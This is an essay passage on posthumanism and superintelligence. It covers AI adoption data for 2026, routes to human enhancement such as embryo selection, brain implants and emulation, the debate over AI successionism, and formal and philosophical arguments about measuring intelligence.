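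Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Narayanan denies that AI can substitute so broadly, because he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks. They disagree largely about the last few per cent of the work. Nobody can measure that share in advance, because people discover which parts of a job are hard to automate by trying to automate it.

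### How far AI had changed work by late 2026

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. The surveys are compatible because large companies employ many people and some employees use AI on their own initiative.

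The effect on profits is less widespread. In McKinsey's (2026) *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, close to the 39% in the 2025 survey. Companies that use AI may be passing the gains on to customers or spending them on the transition, so AI could have benefits that don't show up in profits. The result fits the history of electricity, in which factories bought electric motors long before they gained much from them.

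Wider economic figures also look ordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Thompson, who observed in May 2026 that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

Science is a better place to look for early effects, because scientists took up AI quickly and much of their work is intellectual. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves time for about 21% more work, which is useful but far less than the speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a few years.

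About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The task model predicts this, because faster thinking produces more ideas, which then have to wait for a laboratory. However, the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey covers their use of the AI available in 2026, most of which could not run a laboratory.

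### The world of 2026 against Bostrom's criteria

None of Bostrom's five specific criteria has been close to fulfilment in 2026.

| Criterion | The world in 2026 |
|---|---|
| More than a trillion people | About 8.3 billion, so population would have to grow 120-fold |
| Life expectancy above 500 years | About 73 years, so it would have to rise almost sevenfold |
| Many people far above today's maximum cognitive ability | No known treatment or device does this for anyone |
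| Near-complete control over what the senses receive | Virtual reality exists, but few people spend much of their time in it |
| Psychological suffering becoming rare | In 2025 the World Health Organization counted over a billion people with mental health conditions |

Life expectancy has risen by about six years since Bostrom gave it as 67. At that pace, reaching 500 would take more than a thousand years.

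Bostrom's cognitive criterion concerns what a large share of people can do, and asking an AI for a proof does not make someone a better mathematician. The criterion would be harder to judge if AI systems counted as people, because AI already exceeds nearly everyone at some intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

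The automation of intellectual work is the obvious candidate for the remaining criterion, Bostrom's catch-all for changes comparable to the others, such as living for 500 years. It might eventually qualify, but a change that large should be hard to miss, and most US employees still do not use AI every day. Humanity in 2026 has machines that can do things no person has done, yet by Bostrom's definition it is still in the human condition. Experience so far therefore gives little support to the assumption that greater intelligence changes human life and not only test scores.

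### What slow adoption implies about future systems

Slow adoption is good evidence against the view that a capability changes society as soon as it exists. It is much weaker evidence about systems nobody has built, because people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect ordinary growth until AI can do nearly all the work.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of an eventual explosion. They also think adoption in 2026 had an 80% chance of looking as slow as it does if an explosion is coming, and a 95% chance if none is. After seeing the adoption figures, they should lower their probability of an explosion from 50% to about 46%. The evidence would matter far more to someone who had predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

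AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, without waiting for law firms, hospitals or the rest of the economy to adopt it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to develop expertise. For a long time, a few organisations might have vastly superhuman systems while most people live much as before.

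Later systems may also be easier to adopt. Factory owners had to redesign their plants around electric motors themselves, but a sufficiently capable AI could help to build the product, rewrite the procedures and train the staff. Falling prices may also speed adoption. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment growth slows. At a fourfold annual fall, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect this to make much intellectual work a cheap commodity even if the best models do not improve. But neither lower prices nor AI help with adoption would shorten a trial that has to observe patients for five years.

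Better adoption statistics may not resolve the disagreement between the two sides. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

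## Enhanced humans or machine successors: who would be posthuman

Descriptions of the posthuman transition often treat two routes as one: enhancing human cognition and building machines far more capable than people. The routes differ greatly in speed and might leave different beings in charge. The main proposals for enhancing humans are choosing embryos, connecting brains to computers, and running human minds as software.

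### Choosing embryos for intelligence

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, so someone has to choose which one to transfer to the womb. Genetic tests can reliably find an extra chromosome or a single mutation that causes a disease such as sickle cell anaemia. Intelligence is harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects, and parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

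Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated that if parents chose the best of ten embryos, the child's IQ would on average be 11.5 points higher than if they had chosen at random. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

A simple formula reproduces the figure:

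gain = i × 15 × √(v/2)

Here i is how far the best of a group lies above the group's average, in standard deviations, and is about 1.54 for a group of ten. The standard deviation of IQ in the population is 15 points. The share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts is v, which the formula halves because genetic variation among siblings is only about half that in the population. A gain of 11.5 points requires a v of 0.5. In 2026 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics reported a v of about 0.19 for its score.

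| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points if v is 0.5 | Gain if v is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

More embryos help less and less. Choosing from 1,000 instead of ten only about doubles the gain.

Nucleus estimates that the embryos with the highest and lowest scores in a group of ten would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Parents who pick the top embryo should expect a gain of only about half that, 7.2 points, over an average embryo, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry. Nobody has yet followed children selected this way to see how intelligent they become.

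Real gains would be smaller still, because many IVF patients have only a few embryos and the best one may not survive storage or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated that the best score available in 2016 could add about 3 points if parents chose from ten embryos. After accounting for losses in two real groups of patients, it put the feasible gains at 0.39 and 0.68 points. Scores have improved a good deal since then, but these losses still reduce the gain.

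*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional bodies have called the new services premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening even for diseases, and places selection for intelligence outside reproductive medicine. One concern is that the same gene can affect several traits, so selecting for one may change another. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

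Even if the company's estimate is right, gaining 7.2 IQ points per generation is a very slow way to become posthuman. The most intelligent person in a population of eight billion should be about six standard deviations above average. Bostrom's cognitive threshold is two standard deviations higher still, roughly 120 IQ points above today's average. Reaching it at that rate would take about 17 generations, or 500 years. IQ tests can't measure anything in that range, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but "likely not drastic" effects over 50 years.

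### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which would compress many generations into a few years. Laboratory staff would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten rounds would add at most 130 IQ points, about what Bostrom's threshold requires.

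Nobody can yet do iterated embryo selection with human cells, and the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such eggs or sperm. If ten rounds of selection started that year, the first children would be born around 2039 and reach adulthood in the late 2050s.

Parents might not want to use the method either. It needs many donors, because repeated crosses within a small group would cause inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them. In three surveys, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and rose dramatically afterwards.

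Gene editing is not limited by the number of embryos, but each edit adds little to intelligence and can damage the cell, and researchers mostly don't know which variants cause differences in intelligence. Cloning an exceptional person could not improve on that person's genes.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records or stimulates brain activity, usually through implanted electrodes. Supporters hope that implants could one day provide perfect recall or fast arithmetic. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, Bostrom considered interfaces unlikely to lead to superintelligence, partly because of the health risks of brain surgery. Healthy people can also get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body. The eyes already take in information very quickly, but making sense of it is slow.

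Research up to 2026 mostly concerned people who had lost an ability. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman with a paralysing disease whose implant let her produce 62 words a minute by attempting to speak, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. By September 2025, the company Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people to let them control computers by thought. Such devices can transform a patient's life, but they bring people closer to the normal human range, not beyond it.

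A faster connection to an AI system would not necessarily make the person more intelligent either. If the AI did the difficult thinking, the person would have a better assistant. If the person had to understand and approve each step, the pair could work no faster than the person could think.

### Running a brain as software

Chalmers's objection that a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy applies to the quality of a mind. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues that whole brain emulation could bring rapid change through quantity alone. He describes three steps:

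1. Scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by preserving the tissue in a glass-like state, slicing it automatically and photographing the slices through microscopes.
2. Use image processing to reconstruct the network of neurons, and combine this map with models of how each type of neuron works.
3. Run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

These steps can compensate for one another. A very detailed scan and a very powerful computer would reduce the need to understand the brain, because the emulation could include details that might turn out not to matter. With a poorer scan, scientists would have to know which details they could leave out.

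Once one emulation existed, copying it might take minutes or hours. If copying took an hour and every copy could be copied in turn, there would be more than 1,000 emulations after ten hours and more than a million after 20, given enough computers to run them. Like copies of an AI system, they would start with all the original's skills. Better software might then let them think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Bostrom concludes that an intelligence explosion would be realistic even if nobody designed a better kind of mind.

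Hardware may limit the number of emulations more than the copying time suggests. If the first emulation needed an entire supercomputer, a second would need another, and the population could grow only as fast as people built computers or made the software more efficient.

Researchers have made progress on the first two steps, but only for small brains or small pieces of them. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues used the wiring diagram to build a simplified working model and predict which neurons control feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

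In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume. The same year, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex of about nine million neurons, but they did not reproduce the wiring of any particular mouse. By late 2026, nobody had emulated the brain of an individual mouse or person.

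A map of the wiring is also not enough. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but it did not show how strongly each connection acts or how the connections change with experience. An emulation meant to preserve someone's memories would have to reproduce both accurately.

### How the routes compare in speed

| Route | Time for one round of improvement | State of the work in late 2026 |
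|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | A human generation, about 25 to 30 years | Companies sell predictions, and nobody has measured the results in adults |
| Iterated embryo selection | Perhaps six months per cycle, then about 20 years for a child to grow up | Not yet possible with human cells |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Years to develop and test a new implant | Small trials, mainly in people with paralysis |
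| Whole brain emulation | Minutes or hours for a copy, but only after the first success | Complete wiring map of a fly's brain |
| Machines | Months to develop a new model | In everyday use |

Biology makes the first two routes slow, and better AI can't speed them up much. AI might design a much more accurate polygenic score in a week, but the child would still need two decades to grow up. In that time, AI developers could go through dozens of generations of models. A transition that begins with enhanced people therefore requires either slow progress in AI or a deliberate decision to wait.

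Emulation is the exception, because an uploaded person would have most of the advantages of a machine. However, AI systems are software from the start and can already copy themselves without anyone scanning a brain. Emulation could overtake AI only if scanning became practical before AI researchers found another way to build general intelligence. AI might also help complete emulation research, in which case people would become posthuman after machines did.

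### Bostrom's argument for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom calls an individual being posthuman if it has at least one general capacity far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: staying healthy, thinking, and feeling emotions and responding to them well.

Bostrom argues that some ways of being posthuman would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman. He asks the reader to imagine improving gradually. At first your health gets better and you learn more easily. Later you can follow arguments and enjoy music that once meant nothing to you, and on your 170th birthday you feel stronger than ever. He thinks people already value health, understanding and emotional depth, so they have reason to want more of them than a human body allows.

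This argument concerns what would be desirable for an individual. It does not show that the technology will work or that society would benefit. It also depends on the person surviving the change, which is easier to believe if the improvement is gradual, since a child becomes a very different adult without ceasing to exist. Bostrom leaves open whether an uploaded mind would be the same person or only someone very similar.

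### Agar's case against radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against four supporters of radical enhancement: Kurzweil, Bostrom, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey and the sociologist James Hughes. His argument rests on species-relativism, the view that people's values depend on the kind of beings they are. Experiences that would be wonderful for a posthuman may therefore give a human no reason to become one.

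Agar also expects radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from those of ordinary people. Even kind ones would threaten human autonomy, because people would live under a power they could not understand. He later added that such beings might have a higher moral status than people, which might entitle them to sacrifice people for important ends, much as people now sacrifice animals in medical research.

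In an earlier exchange, Agar compared posthumans to dogs. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, but that is no reason for people to adopt dogs' values, and Agar asked why posthumans' better minds should be any different. In his reply, excerpted in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom agrees that something is not valuable just because some posthuman would value it, since posthumans might be mistaken too.

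But Bostrom points to a theory on which something is valuable for you if you would want to want it once you fully understood it. On this theory, your values could include things that you would have to become posthuman to achieve, or even to understand. However, anyone who fully understands posthuman life may already be posthuman. Bostrom's reply works if that being is still you, but otherwise Agar can say that its opinion is irrelevant.

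### Hughes turns the argument against machines

Hughes, one of Agar's four targets, now accepts much of Agar's argument. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) argues that Agar was right to fear an incomprehensible power with interests of its own, but that this description fits superintelligent machines much better than enhanced people.

His reason is continuity. People have already adopted eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants without splitting into separate species. A woman who gets a neural implant for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing still has parents, votes and pays taxes. Enhanced people would also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. Superintelligent machines, he writes, are "arriving all at once" and even their creators don't understand them.

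Hughes has argued for decades that moral status should depend on consciousness, not species, and he would eventually admit some machines under what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machine minds. Democratic states would examine a machine's values and behaviour and extend its legal rights as it earned trust. He expects only some machines to be suitable citizens, because possible machine minds vary far more than the minds mammalian evolution has produced.

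His distinction works well for glasses and pacemakers, but less well for enhancements that would make someone posthuman. In a single human generation, iterated embryo selection could produce children about as far from today's average as Bostrom's threshold. An uploaded mind could make a million copies of itself in a day. In both cases, human enhancement would cause the discontinuity that Agar feared. An enhanced population might also end up very distant from unenhanced people through small steps, even if no single treatment divided them.

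The contrast with machines is also less sharp than Hughes suggests. He argues that the boundary between human and posthuman is arbitrary, but Genewein and colleagues expect the boundary between ordinary AI and superintelligence to be gradual too. His two cases differ mainly because enhanced people, unlike machines, begin with human attachments and legal obligations.

Hughes also thinks Agar's fears already apply to billionaires, whose wealth gives them surveillance, legal power and control over information. This uses the word "posthuman" very loosely, but it points to a problem with gradual enhancement that Hughes needs to address. If only rich people could afford the best treatments, medicine could widen the gap he complains about. He relies on governments to fund enhancement and distribute it fairly.

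### Machines as rightful heirs

Some people would welcome being replaced by AI. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and want to hand over the world to it, even if humans go extinct. Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, quotes this definition when discussing the position in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026).

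The position dates back at least to 1988, when Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in his book of that name. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that succession from humans to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Successionists usually argue that a mind's moral worth does not depend on what it is made of. They say that if machines could be wiser, happier or more moral than people, holding them back would be mere prejudice.

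The premise about moral worth is plausible, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If machines deserve moral consideration, people may have to treat them well or share resources with them, but that doesn't require giving them everything. Hughes makes a similar point with his immigration policy, under which admitting new members to the moral community does not mean allowing them to murder or subjugate the existing ones. An outcome can also be inevitable and still be bad, as most people think death is.

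Successionists also assume that machines would be conscious, or would have some other quality that makes their existence worthwhile. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a society with astonishing technology and nobody to benefit from it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Handing the world to machines before anyone knows whether they have experiences would risk creating such a society.

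Häggström, the statistician who called Bostrom's 2026 position abhorrent, has also written an essay criticizing successionists, people who welcome humanity's replacement. Bostrom is not a successionist, since he wants superintelligence largely for the sake of people alive now, but the two views could lead people to take similar risks.

Elon Musk's remarks show how hard it can be to tell who holds the view. In 2014 he said he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then loads a larger one. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans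 with machines. In the post, Musk praises what the machines would achieve but doesn't state what should happen to people.

### Torres's claim about the wider movement

Torres argues that attention to successionists hides a more common form of the same idea. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres popularised the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced these movements' enthusiasm for AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. They called for AI systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test.

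In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel then said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. According to Torres, most people in these movements want posthumans to replace biological humans, and want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. They disagree with successionists about which posthumans should take over.

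Torres divides the agenda into two steps. People first create or become posthumans, and posthumans then replace humanity. Someone who accepts only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view implausible because posthumans would see little reason to keep humans around, who would be useless to them and use up resources they wanted.

Torres has good evidence that prominent people in AI are interested in the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and he signed up with a company that offered to preserve his brain so it could be digitised later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations, though he warned of the risks.

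The evidence that they favour the second step is much weaker. Torres concedes that Altman does not appear to be a successionist and that Amodei would probably never say publicly that humans should die out. Torres argues that replacement would follow from what they want. But someone can wrongly expect humans and posthumans to coexist without wanting humans to disappear.

The dispute is also partly about the word "extinction". If everyone eventually chose to upload, no biological humans would be left, even if nobody had been killed. Torres would call this a form of extinction, Bostrom classifies it as posthumanity, and Baum and colleagues would say that human civilisation had continued. None of these labels indicates whether people chose freely. Those who refused to upload might become unable to earn a living or influence politics, and might then give in.

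### How the people criticised reply

In a 2023 reply to Gebru and Torres, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that the acronym groups people with opposing politics into one movement and leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hope about technology. Hughes's 2026 essay supports the objection, because he favours radical enhancement but rejects handing the world to machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky is also hard to classify. Torres counts him among those who would like digital beings to replace biological humans, yet he has campaigned for an international ban on building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

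In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander defends eventually building superintelligence, once scientists have had enough time to make it safe. He thinks a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres interprets this as support for human extinction. But Alexander assumes in the letter that people would benefit from superintelligence, so he and Torres disagree partly about whether a civilisation run by machines would still belong to people.

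Torres also says that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital posthumans to take over, but cites no survey. Supporters reply that people might change their minds once they understood the benefits. That could happen, as it did with IVF, but the possibility does not entitle a few companies to act before people have changed their minds.

### Roden's test of independence

In *Posthuman Life* (2015), the philosopher David Roden defines posthumans without specifying how intelligent they are or what they are made of. He describes human society as a network that includes people, institutions, tools and domesticated animals. Posthumans would be biological or artificial descendants of this network that technical change had enabled to leave it and pursue their own ends. Roden calls this departure "disconnection".

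Intelligence alone is not enough for disconnection. An AI system that outperformed every human expert would still belong to the human network if it ran on a company's computers and worked on problems for the company's customers. Drexler's superintelligent services would never become posthuman in this sense. A machine that could obtain its own energy, maintain its own hardware and choose its own aims might qualify even if it were no more intelligent than a person.

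Enhanced people are less likely to meet the test. A woman with a neural implant relies on her doctors, employer and family, and has reasons to stay in the network that have nothing to do with usefulness. Machines belong to it mainly because people find them useful and supply what they need to run, so little else would hold them there if they no longer needed that supply. Roden's account therefore fits machines better, though it doesn't exclude people. A colony of uploaded minds with its own power stations could disconnect too, and so could a group of enhanced people who settled on another planet and stopped trading with Earth.

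Roden's and Bostrom's definitions can classify the same case differently. If a trillion people lived for 500 years in a single human society, they would meet two of Bostrom's criteria, but none of them would be posthuman in Roden's sense. A few independent machines on a remote asteroid would be posthuman by Roden's definition even if life on Earth did not change.

Roden also doubts that anyone can work out in advance what posthuman lives would be like or whether they would be worth living. He thinks people could find out only by creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. Gradual enhancement at least allows people to stop after each step and compare their experiences, whereas they may not be able to repeat the experiment once a machine has disconnected.

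## Whether intelligence is one scale with much room above humans

A machine can be vastly more intelligent than people only if the two can be compared and human ability is not already close to the maximum. These are the first two of the six assumptions behind a transition through superhuman AI. A formal theory of intelligence supports both in principle, but nobody can build the ideal agent it describes. The AI systems of 2026 are far ahead of people at some kinds of work and behind them at others, so it is hard to say what level they have reached.

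### A measure that covers every agent

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure of intelligence. Both are among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, in which Genewein and colleagues use the measure to support their idea of a continuum from AGI to ASI. It imagines placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, recording how much reward the agent collects in each, and taking a weighted average:

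Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in it. An environment includes a task as well as a world, because it determines which outcomes earn a reward. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

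Giving simple environments more weight makes looking for simple patterns an advantage. If every conceivable environment counted equally, no way of learning would beat any other on average, because for each environment in which a lesson from experience helps, there is another in which it misleads.

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones, and updates these as it makes observations. Before each action, it calculates which plan would bring the most reward on average across the remaining possibilities. It needs no separate drive to explore, because learning about its environment usually leads to more reward later.

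No agent does better than AIXI on the weighted average across environments, though a program written only for chess might beat it at chess. AIXI is also a way of learning, so a fair comparison would set it against the method for training a language model, or set a trained model against an AIXI that has seen the same data.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that never finish, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general either, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but simple versions need enormously more of it for each modest gain.

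### What the theory shows about room above humans

A person also acts and receives feedback, so in principle they have a Legg-Hutter score, which cannot be higher than AIXI's. People forget, get tired and misjudge probabilities, so they very probably score below the maximum. The theory therefore supports the claim that there is some room above humans.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not show how much room there is above humans. They capped the total reward in each environment at 1, and the environments' weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. If people scored 0.4, no system could score more than two and a half times as high, and none could be "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" on this scale. A small difference in score might still separate a person from a system that could do all of science alone, but nobody knows whether it would.

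The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and changing the language might change which of two agents ranks higher. Theorists often consider the choice unimportant because a fixed-length interpreter can translate any language into any other, but a 100-bit interpreter could change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice. They also mention the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds is the wrong measure for AI that people want to use in our world.

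AIXI cannot represent itself in its model of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. A real AI runs on hardware that its own actions could damage. A 2025 extension of the theory tries to address this limitation.

Genewein and colleagues see a link between AIXI and systems people can build. AIXI combines an ideal predictor with planning. A language model trained to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited version of the predictor, and software that lets the model search and plan might supply the planning. This gives some reason to think that present methods could lead to ASI, but Genewein and colleagues call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, since knowing thermodynamics does not immediately enable anyone to build a modern engine.

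### Chollet's objection about setting and learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence always depends on its setting. For example, he suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the seabed. He also argued that most human ability comes from language, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone might achieve little.

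AI systems can use the same libraries, computers and markets as people, so their environment need not hold them back. A mind can also succeed well outside the environment that shaped it. Human brains evolved in small groups of foragers, yet people went on to build satellites.

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a wide variety of skills. Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, where inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. By this standard, a program that masters a game after a million rounds of practice could be less intelligent than a person who plays slightly worse after ten.

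This is a different scale, but it does not rule out superhuman intelligence. AIXI would also be at or near the top, because its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average for a given amount of data. The two scales can rank real systems differently, though. An inefficient learner that has read most of the internet could have far more effect on the world than an efficient one that has read very little.

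ARC-AGI-3, a recent test in Chollet's series, puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive games and leaves it to work out the rules. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. According to MindStudio, a vendor of AI tools, OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps and compared its results with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The ARC Prize team called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

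The result makes it much harder to argue that AI cannot adapt to new problems. It is weaker evidence of how efficient the model is by Chollet's measure, because the score does not account for the data and computing power OpenAI had already used to train the model.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which almost no person could do, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

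Some comparisons do not need a single scale. If a machine outperformed people at every task, it would rank above them however the tasks were weighted. The definition of ASI nearly meets this condition, since it requires superiority on virtually all tasks.

Kelly's objection is much stronger when the machine and the human are each better at something, because their ranking then depends on how much each skill counts. Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 35 at judgement, while a human expert scores 60 and 80. If both skills count equally, the expert leads by 70 to 65. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, the machine leads by 77 to 66.

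Real AI models also rank differently depending on the skill measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company and a mathematics department could reasonably disagree about which model is more capable.

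GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out fields such as government and real estate to track the work for which the best models would be most valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. The selection of fields suits their purpose, but it makes the ranking depend partly on their judgement of which tasks matter.

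Still, a single index can be useful if skills tend to improve together. The models in Lee's comparison differ by only a few points in each field, and successive models have generally improved at both mathematics and programming. This supports a rough common scale for current AI models, but it does not show that people belong on the same scale.

### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

At a machine learning conference in 2023, the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman, which would mean being more than human. She thinks the label "superhuman" devalues human agency by treating a person as a collection of task scores.

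People who call a machine "superhuman" usually mean only that it performs better than humans, and Vallor's objection does not show that such a machine is impossible. A system that designs better chips could change the world without having empathy. Vallor also agrees with Bengio that governments urgently need to control powerful but unreliable AI systems.

Her distinction matters more for the claim that machines would be humanity's rightful heirs. High scores alone cannot support that claim. Bostrom's account of posthuman individuals also includes emotional capacities, so an ASI could surpass every expert without exceeding people in everything he values.

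The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises an objection that is easier to test. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that intelligence tests miss the ability to choose worthwhile goals and to judge when to persist, change direction or give up. He also believes that human thought depends on living in a body, with hunger, pain and fear. Nobody can directly measure whether a machine feels anything, but its choice of goals and its judgement affect the quality of its work.

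### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they might not agree on how far apart the systems are. Ord uses chess to illustrate this, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. Suppose that a program gains 400 Elo points a year, and ignore draws:

| Year | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original version | Wins in 1,000 games against it |
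|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 909 |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 990 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 999 |

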